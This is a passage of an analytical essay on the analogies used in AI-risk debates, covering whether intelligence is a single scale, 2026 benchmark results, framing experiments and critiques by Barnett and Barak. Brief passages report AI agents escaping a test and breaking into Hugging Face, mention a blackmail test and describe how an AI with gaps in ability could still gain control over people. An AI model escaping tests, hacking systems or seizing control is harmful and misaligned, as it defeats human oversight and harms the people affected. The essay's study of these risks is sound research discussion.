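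The size of the country matters as well. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Adolescence of Technology* thought that people could plausibly cope with 50 million geniuses, but not with 50 trillion in the asteroid belt thinking 10,000 times as fast as we do, and found it suspicious that the challenge should be exactly the size of a country. Mowshowitz likewise objects that the essay deals only with modest gains in ability, as if progress mostly stopped there. Amodei could answer that the country comes first, and that people who can't manage it will never face anything larger. But he also expects AI to build its own successors before long, so people might soon have to deal with something much harder to manage than the geniuses.

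### One ladder or many

The comparisons rank gods, geniuses and Russell's superior aliens above humans, and gorillas and ants below us, which assumes that intelligence is a single scale. The word "superintelligence" suggests the same thing. The US government began using it officially, as two words, in September 2026, when it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after a summit between their presidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Days later President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors at existing companies, so officials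 now use the term for today's industry as well as for a possible future machine.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla. Nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also likes the word "alien", but he sees an AI's strangeness as its main benefit, since a different kind of mind might solve problems that ours can't.

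Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Expressing general intelligence as one number requires deciding how much each goal counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to decide. Here is a made-up example with scores out of 100.

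| | Maths | Persuasion | Folding laundry | Average if all count equally | Average if maths counts 60%, persuasion 30% and laundry 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 60 | 5 | 53.3 | 75.5 |
| Person | 40 | 55 | 90 | 61.7 | 49.5 |

The person is more intelligent on one set of weights and the AI on the other. But if the AI's laundry score rose to 95, it would be ahead at everything and so more intelligent whatever the weights. "Smarter" has a meaning in that case, so Kelly goes too far. A superintelligence would likewise be far ahead at nearly every cognitive task, so the idea doesn't require ranking all minds on a single scale. Kelly's remaining objection is a forecast that nobody will build such a machine.

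He gives two main reasons for this forecast. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything should lose to minds built for particular jobs. And after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although machines as a group do.

### The test of 2026

The first of these reasons is weaker than it was. Companies now sell general systems that handle law, medicine, programming and conversation, and these systems have improved at most of these tasks at the same time. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, but was now helping with unsolved mathematical problems and writing nearly all the code for some of the best engineers he knew. Amodei sells AI, but outside tests support his claim about mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the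 best AI scored about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

Kelly also said in 2017 that he could find no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. METR has since measured the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. The tasks mostly involve software, so this isn't a measure of intelligence in general, but it is the kind of evidence Kelly said he couldn't find.

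Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view has held up better so far. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field, and GPT-6 Astra does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. AI agents show a similar pattern when they do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

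These gaps can close quickly, however. In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%. On the same day as its 62.7% result, Astra reached 99.9% when it ran with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, because they predict that some gaps will remain as long as AI works so differently from a brain, but don't say which ones. Still, it is unwise to rely on any particular gap lasting.

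### Taking control with gaps in ability

An AI could gain control over people even if it were bad at many things, such as folding laundry, that have little to do with power. Lacking an important skill may not matter either, if others can supply it. In Mexico, Cortés spoke neither Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, nor Maya. Malintzin, an enslaved woman given to him, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and a shipwrecked Spaniard translated the Maya into Spanish. An AI with poor eyesight or no hands could similarly pay people to look at things or lift them.

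AI systems can also become able to do serious harm before they are competent at ordinary tasks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of about 30% on its puzzles. Anyone who had judged those systems by the puzzles would have underestimated them badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a system's general ability by such failures, and point out that nobody takes human susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

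Gaps in an AI's abilities could still help people keep control if they found the right one first. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program showed that KataGo often failed to detect an opponent slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a trick no good human player would have fallen for. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

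This is strange intelligence of the kind that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, and it let a much weaker player win. But the researchers could play their copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its defeats. People can probe AI systems in the same way while they control them, but they would have to find an escaped system's weakness without such repeated testing.

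## What experiments show about the effect on audiences

Comparing AI to gorillas or gods may change what people believe about it, whether or not the comparison is a good argument. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts differently changes how people judge them. Most experiments on framing by metaphor are about subjects other than AI, and the best known are about crime.

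### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how the imaginary city of Addison should reduce crime. All the students read the same crime figures, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, was suggested by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest of both groups suggested social reforms, such as better schools.

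These answers match what people would do about a real beast or virus. In a separate survey of 28 people, everyone who imagined a wild beast in a city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. The students seem to have carried over a plan from the beast or virus to the problem it was compared to, as we would expect from Gentner's theory of analogy.

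In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus". Of those who read "beast", 71% suggested enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". In a third, people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, and the difference disappeared. The word apparently mattered only when it described the crime. The metaphor's position may matter too. It affected which issues people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. This is less certain, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested the two positions in separate experiments with fewer than 200 people each.

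Only 3% of the students in the first experiment identified the metaphor as important to their answer. Most pointed to the crime figures, which were the same for everyone. If comparisons between AI and animals also influence people without their noticing, asking people why they are worried about AI won't reveal how much a comparison contributed.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found a similar effect when people chose from a list of measures instead of thinking of their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, failed to replicate this in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a version of the text that called crime simply "a problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could reinforce either metaphor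 later in the text. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the text.

The choice of metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The original experiments could not have shown this, because they had no neutral version and did not measure people's views before the reading. Similarly, a text that compares people to gorillas might make readers more worried only because it is about AI being dangerous.

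Steen and colleagues calculated that each of their first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, and that they would need at least 967 people to have an 80% chance. They recruited enough people for the fourth experiment to meet that target and still detected no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the missing effect to one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had once rated these programmes 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, the effect reappeared in the fourth experiment's data. This result deserves some suspicion because it depends on reclassifying one answer afterwards, and the earlier rating came from only 35 people.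 Their better evidence is a new experiment in which the metaphor again had an effect when 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform, with no ambiguous answer in between.

The effect is probably real but small, and it can easily disappear when the materials change. A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard, which combined the results of many studies, found a similarly small effect for metaphor in general. Metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones, with an average correlation of about 0.07. If opinion is otherwise evenly split, that corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points between people who read the metaphor and people who read the literal version. The first crime experiment found a gap of 18 points, but that was between two metaphors that encouraged different answers. We can't infer the effect of a detailed comparison with gorillas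 from either figure, because such a comparison gives people a causal story as well as a vivid word.

### Ten arguments and a text about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll that comes closest to testing the species comparison. In 2024 the group questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

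Ten of the texts were arguments that AI poses an existential risk. One of these was the second species argument, that AI with superior abilities would dominate us as we dominate other animals. The eleventh text was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

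In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. So the poll is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

On average, participants found the text about music more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, which is an even stronger reason to doubt that people can tell a good argument from a bad one. However, it ranked third from last at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and some of the changes were probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their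 estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing greater power, dangerous new tools and change that comes too fast to manage. AI Impacts summed these up as normal human processes getting out of hand. The second species argument and others about dangerous new agents raised estimates less. The numbers are much too small to conclude from this ranking that speakers should drop the gorilla comparison and talk about people instead.

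With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 people read each one. If 9 of the 45 raise their estimates, that is 20%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Two arguments would have to differ by about 17 points, or 7 or 8 people, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Eleven texts make 55 pairs, so we would expect two or three pairs to differ by that much through luck alone. A pollster would need about 1,100 readers for each argument to have an 80% chance of telling one that moves 25% of readers from one that moves 20%. Combining the arguments into groups of three helps a little, but someone who chooses the groups after seeing the results can always find a pattern.

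The clearest result concerned the effect of counterarguments, which AI Impacts had not set out to study. At first it listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in other rounds, estimates rose overall. It didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds might have contributed, but the counterarguments are the obvious explanation.

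Readers saw no replies to the counterarguments, and someone commenting on the poll suggested adding replies to see whether the effect would disappear. Until somebody tries this, a speaker who uses the gorilla comparison can't assume that it will still persuade people after the first objection. People who hear about gorillas, and then hear that elephants don't rule beetles, might end up less worried than they were before.

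The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although people who warn about AI often use it. Its text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts give to human extinction. The average participant's estimate was 24%, so the same commenter suggested that participants may have moved towards the experts' lower number. If so, they understood the argument, and it gave them a reason to worry less.

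### Writing about AI as if it were a person

Comparing AI to children and mothers encourages people to think of it as a kind of person, and ordinary phrases such as "the model thinks" may do the same. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as wishes or understanding, to something that is not human. Critics have long argued that anthropomorphic wording misleads the public about AI, but few had tested this.

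*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run at New York University with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers used five sets of articles, two of which gave the same information about language models in different words. One set described the models as systems for which nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other as systems for which nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another two sets did the same for recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

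The fifth set, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three alarming articles, including one about Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI and Anthropic's account of the blackmail test. These texts compare AI to nuclear weapons but not to another species. The researchers included them to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to weigh the results. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here the hypotheses are that the wording had some effect and that it had none. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. A reader who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should then be about 88% sure that the wording had no effect. The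 researchers treated factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a study that was too small to tell.

When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording. The results on fears about losing control of AI favoured no effect by a factor of about 7. The only inconclusive measure was whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

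These factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected to see. On a five-point scale, they treated half a point as a small but meaningful effect. If they had expected effects half that size, the factor for losing control of language models would have dropped from 1.9 to 1.1, which is no evidence either way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of wording than against a slight one. Hou and colleagues also point out that they tested only a single session, and that years of reading about machines that think and want things might have more influence.

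The alarming articles did change some views:

| Opinion, on a five-point scale | Change after the alarming articles | Change after the other four sets | Bayes factor for a change after the alarming articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | 147,324 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | 37 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | 0.68 |

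People thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, even among people who had just read about AI systems going rogue, probably because the statements changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. We would expect less agreement with the stronger statements whatever people had read.

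For this reason, the inconclusive factor of 0.68 doesn't show that alarming articles leave fears about control unchanged. Agreement fell least among people who read those articles, about 0.2 points less than among people who read about language models. The difference may be an effect of the articles, but Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the group that read them. The result for society is the most secure of the three because people answered the same question both times.

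Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results fit that conclusion, but the alarming articles differed from the others in many ways, so it is unclear which difference affected readers. A comparison with gorillas adds substance, since it tells people how one species came to depend on another. The finding that the word "thinks" has little effect therefore doesn't show that the gorilla comparison has little effect.

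### Toddlers, professionals and thieves

A comparison can change how people treat an AI system they are using. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues reported an experiment in which 260 people planned a trip with a chatbot. A hidden person wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing how the researchers had introduced it. Some participants expected something like a toddler, and others something like a trained professional. Those who expected less rated the chatbot higher and were keener to use it again, although it performed equally well in both cases.

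In another of their studies, people who had not yet used a chatbot preferred to try one that sounded more competent. So a flattering comparison attracted users, who were then disappointed and revised their impression within minutes of using the chatbot. Nobody can check a comparison between superintelligence and a god or a mother in this way, so it might influence people for much longer.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected about 12,000 answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a friend, a library, a brain, a thief and a god.

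The researchers also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". By this measure, AI's human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and its warmth, measured separately, rose by 41%. These figures are more than two years old, so they may not describe how Americans see AI now.

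People who called AI a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less and be less willing to use it. Warnings about "god-like AI" may therefore fail to alarm listeners who already think of a god as something to rely on, as the people who felt "blessed by the algorithm" did. Together with the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, the common metaphors accounted for about a fifth of the differences in trust. But the study can't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may pick friendlier metaphors.

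### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners want to know which warnings make people act, and these may not be the ones people believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, run in October 2025 by the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

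Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. They did better among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers that nobody has experienced. The test measured which messages people preferred and didn't examine any of these explanations.

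Because this method forces people to choose, it shows which message is weaker but not whether the weaker one works. Someone who finds all four messages alarming must still call one the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower the average considerably. In the mental health theme, one message about AI as a therapist did so poorly that leaving it out would have raised the average to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter.

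In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. People worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about the immediate harms. This is compatible with the survey of 18 messages, because a warning about extinction can make people more worried about extinction and still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition.

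Longer events may change people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered a survey both before and after the event.

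These 89 people were already very worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from between 40 and 60% before the talk to between 60 and 80% afterwards. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answers. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

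People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Two people are far too few to show that experts find the case weak. Experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before, which may be why newcomers changed their estimates more.

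Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and no comparison group heard a different talk. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and some may have felt they ought to look persuaded, even in an anonymous poll. The survey also can't separate the effect of any analogy from that of the other arguments, the discussion or an hour spent thinking about the end of the world.

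### A real incident instead of a comparison

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that an account of something AI systems had done persuaded people whom famous names had not persuaded. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

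The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

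The Hugging Face incident is evidence about AI itself, so the objections that gorillas have no programmers and that Neanderthals couldn't be switched off don't apply to it. But listeners still have to infer that machines could take control of humanity from an incident in which agents hacked a company during a hacking test.

A story about a single incident can also lead people to overestimate how common such incidents are. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say such stories help to raise concern "regardless of how common they may be". That is useful to a campaigner, but listeners who want to judge the danger accurately also need to know how often agents behave like this.

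The real case didn't stop participants from making comparisons either. In August, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script may have prompted this by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction.

That was one of several changes between the rounds. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, so the difference can't be credited to the Hugging Face story alone. The firm doesn't report scores or the number of participants. Still, the executives' warnings got a weak response, and expert opinion also did poorly in the AI Impacts poll. Both results are tentative, but they give some reason to doubt that naming worried experts is enough.

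### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the same argument with and without a comparison to gorillas, Neanderthals or parents. AI Impacts came closest, but its text on the second species argument combined the example of other animals with the reasoning about AI. Even if that text had clearly raised people's estimates, the study could not have shown whether the animal example caused the increase.

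A better experiment would give everyone the same short argument: companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at planning, persuasion and engineering; such an AI could gain control over what happens to people; and how it treated them would depend on goals that developers can't yet set reliably. Each participant would then read one of five endings of equal length, chosen at random.

| Ending | What it adds to the shared argument |
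|---|---|
| Gorillas | Their survival depends on what humans do |
| Neanderthals | They disappeared after modern humans arrived |
| Parent and child | A small child depends on what a far more capable adult wants |
| Plain explanation | The same point about dependence, without a comparison |
| Unrelated text | A passage about AI and music |

The plain explanation is the most important control. If the gorilla comparison raised risk estimates only as much as the plain explanation did, it would have added an image but no further effect on the estimates. The unrelated text would show how much people change their answers after reading only the argument that all groups share. Researchers should write several versions of each ending, since one badly chosen sentence can make a message fail, and should put the comparison first for some readers and last for others.

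Researchers should ask participants separately whether a much more capable AI could gain control, whether it would harm people if it did, and whether people could prevent this, because comparisons tend to blur these conclusions. The gorilla comparison bears mainly on control, so if it also made participants surer that the AI would harm them, they would be inferring more than it supports. The experiment could also show whether readers mistake a claim about what AI could do for a claim about what it would do, which the wording of the best-known gorilla passage makes easy.

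Some questions should test understanding, for example by asking whether the argument requires the AI to hate people. If a comparison helped readers answer these questions correctly, it would have succeeded as an explanation even if their risk estimates didn't change.

Half of the people who read a comparison could then read about the main difference between the two cases, such as the fact that gorillas did not design or test humans. Some of that half could also read a reply to this objection. This would show whether the objection weakens the comparison's effect on readers, and whether a reply restores it. The researchers should publish their questions and scoring method before they collect data, to prevent later disputes about how to classify the answers.

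Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two endings. They would need about 1,100 people for each ending, or 5,500 in all, and more to study the objections and replies. Also asking for an estimate before the text could cut the number to about 400 for each ending, if the two answers are closely related. But people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so the researchers should skip the first question for some participants and check whether that changes the results. They could then ask everyone again a month later to see whether any worry remains after most people have forgotten the wording.

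## How comparisons are selected, and how to test one

Speakers choose their comparisons, and the audience rarely hears about the ones they rejected. Matthew Barnett had asked why Cotra chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, and in January 2024 he extended this objection to most analogies about AI risk. He listed ten that well-known people had used, including aliens, evolution, summoning demons, an octopus, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the Coca-Cola Corporation.

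Barnett thinks people pick these comparisons for the image they evoke. Listeners then take the image as evidence, although it gives them almost no information about how real AI systems work. They may also feel that they have a detailed model of AI when nobody has one, even if the speaker never claimed to offer one. For example, the podcast host Rob Wiblin compared predicting advanced AI to predicting how octopuses would behave if none existed yet and we could study only their ancestors, sea snails. He meant to show how little we know, but a listener could easily remember a clever, slippery animal with nothing in common with us.

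Barnett also complains of a double standard. He says people who worry about AI are quick to explain why it isn't like Google Maps, which engineers wrote line by line, but don't examine the chimpanzee comparison as strictly. He accepts analogies that explain an idea or convey how someone feels. When people offer an analogy as evidence, he wants them to look for all the comparable cases, including those that don't suit their argument. Otherwise, he would rather they argue directly about how developers build and use AI.

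### Replies to Barnett

One commenter replied that most people need concrete examples, and that a side that gave up vivid ones while its opponents kept them would lose. This may be true, though the experiments on audiences support it only weakly. Even if it is true, it doesn't answer Barnett's objection, because a comparison can persuade people and still mislead them.

Barnett expects AI to develop within human society under growing regulation, and calls this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. In another reply, the commenter pointed out that Barnett had no detailed model of future AI either. Anyone who extends a trend has to decide which trend to extend, from which year, and whether to continue it as a straight line or a curve. Those decisions rest on a view about which past cases the future will resemble. I think this is right, but a forecast of rising regulation can at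 least turn out to be wrong by a certain date, while someone would have to say what follows from "AI is like a chimpanzee" before it could be tested.

An analogy may also make one narrow point without claiming any overall likeness. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string without implying that fields are made of string. On this view, asking whether AI is more like an alien or a dog is pointless, because the answer depends on what the speaker wants to show. Barnett largely agreed, but said that on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear AI, he met far more resistance when he compared AI to domestic animals than when he compared it to aliens. He found this odd because nobody has ever met an alien.

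Someone else defended the comparison to aliens, arguing that the word "alien" leads people to expect the unknown, whereas comparing future AI with today's chatbots leads them to assume that familiar patterns will continue. Barnett replied that "alien" often calls up something specific, such as the invaders in a Hollywood film. Nobody seems to have tested which of them is right.

The most practical suggestion was to present analogies in pairs. A speaker would give the comparison they favour and a plausible rival, then explain where between the two they think AI lies. The pair is only useful if an opponent would choose the rival comparison. A commenter said that Cotra's interview had presented such a pair, because Wiblin offered Google Maps as an alternative to the chimpanzee. Barnett answered that hardly any serious optimist thinks of AI as Google Maps.

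### Objections to both sides

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had made similar complaints in 2023, in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He criticized people who play AI down as well as people who fear it.

Critics of language models often call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without any grasp of meaning. Barak accepts that developers train these models to predict the next word or piece of a word, but he argues that we can infer little from this skill about what else a model can do. He compares two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The usual measure of prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next piece. The smaller model's error was 1.97 and the larger model's was 1.73, which correspond to probabilities of about 14% (e^−1.97) and 17.7% (e^−1.73). The larger model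 was therefore only slightly better at prediction, but it answered 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems correctly, against 9.2% for the smaller one.

The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang asked what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original, and Barak replied that 100 million people had already found some use for ChatGPT.

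Barak is equally doubtful about several comparisons that alarm people. He responds to the King Midas and genie comparisons by arguing that researchers have long known that systems over-optimise a stand-in for the real goal, and that they have standard remedies, such as stopping training early. But these remedies work because researchers can check the system against held-back examples, so they help much less when nobody can tell good results from bad ones.

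He quite likes the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, but he thinks it is unlikely. He argues that a very intelligent AI would see the danger of pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences, just as people have learned to diversify their investments. This is also an argument by analogy, with prudent humans as the source, and it needs checking as much as the paperclip example does.

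Barak doubts that the "new species" comparison fits most powerful AI systems, though he is sure that some AI will eventually resemble a creature with goals of its own. His objection weakens predictions about AI in general that rely on the comparison. It is less reassuring about the danger, because even one such system might be dangerous if nothing else could stop it.

Even a correct comparison can miss most of what matters. A "computer" used to be a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers took over that job, but this was a tiny part of their effect on the world. Barak therefore recommends saying "This aspect of AI is like X" instead of "AI is like X". He is similarly cautious about a comparison he favours, between machine learning and human learning. That comparison suggests that AI should learn best by starting with easy material and moving to harder material, as pupils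 do, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of this.

### Ten relations between unequal parties

A speaker can mislead an audience using only true examples. The table below lists ten relationships in which one party is more capable than the other, at least in knowledge or intelligence. Including Neanderthals is doubtful because they may have been as intelligent as modern humans.

| Less capable party | More capable party | Who holds control | Does the less capable party survive? | What produces the result |
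|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Humans | Humans | Yes, but mostly in shrinking numbers | Hunting and forest clearance, with protection in some places |
| Dogs | Humans | Humans | Yes, in the hundreds of millions | People bred them for work and company |
| Cattle | Humans | Humans | Yes, more than a billion | People want meat, milk and leather |
| Passenger pigeons | Humans | Humans | No, the last one died in 1914 | Commercial hunting and forest clearance |
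| Rats | Humans | Neither | Yes | Rats breed fast and live on human food and waste |
| Neanderthals | Modern humans | Modern humans, in the end | No, apart from some of their DNA | Disputed: competition, small numbers or both |
| Infant | Mother | Mostly the mother | Usually | Evolved attachment, and help from other people |
| Elected minister | Expert advisers | Mostly the minister | Yes | Law, the power to dismiss, and a small gap in ability |
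| Customer | Corporation | Shared | Yes | Competition, consumer law and the freedom to leave |
| Parasitic fungus | Ant | The fungus | Yes, though it kills the ant | Evolution fitted the fungus to steer its host |

The fungus belongs to the genus *Ophiocordyceps*. It makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, then kills the ant and grows out of its body.

Someone who wants to alarm an audience can pick gorillas, cattle, passenger pigeons and Neanderthals as comparisons. In all four cases, the more capable party ended up in control. Passenger pigeons and Neanderthals died out, gorillas are endangered, and cattle are raised mainly for food. Dogs, infants, ministers and customers are better choices for reassuring an audience, because they normally survive and are often well treated. Ministers and customers also keep much of the control.

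There are 210 ways to choose four rows from the ten. Of these, 70 include neither of the two extinctions and 28 include both. Depending on which rows they choose, a speaker who offers four examples can truthfully say that the weaker party died out in none of them or in half of them.

Using the whole table removes that trick, but it still gives no probability for AI, because the result depends on which cases are listed and no rule determines the right list. The weaker party died out in two of the ten rows, or 20%. Adding the dodo, the great auk and Steller's sea cow makes it five of thirteen, or 38%. Adding cats, horses, sheep and chickens instead makes it two of fourteen, or 14%.

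An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because it has records of many similar houses and people broadly agree on which houses are similar. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested a good way to tell this kind of estimate from an analogy. If your opponent can keep answering your reference class with another that is just as reasonable, you are both still arguing by analogy.

The rows also aren't independent. Humans are the more capable party in six of them, so those six are largely evidence about one unusual species. None of the ten is a case where the less capable party built the more capable one and tested it first.

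The last column is more useful than any count, because a count hides the differences between cases. Dogs survive because people like them, rats survive even though people dislike them, and ministers keep control because other people enforce the rules. To learn anything about AI from the table, we have to ask which of these causes would still operate between people and a superintelligence.

### A test in five steps

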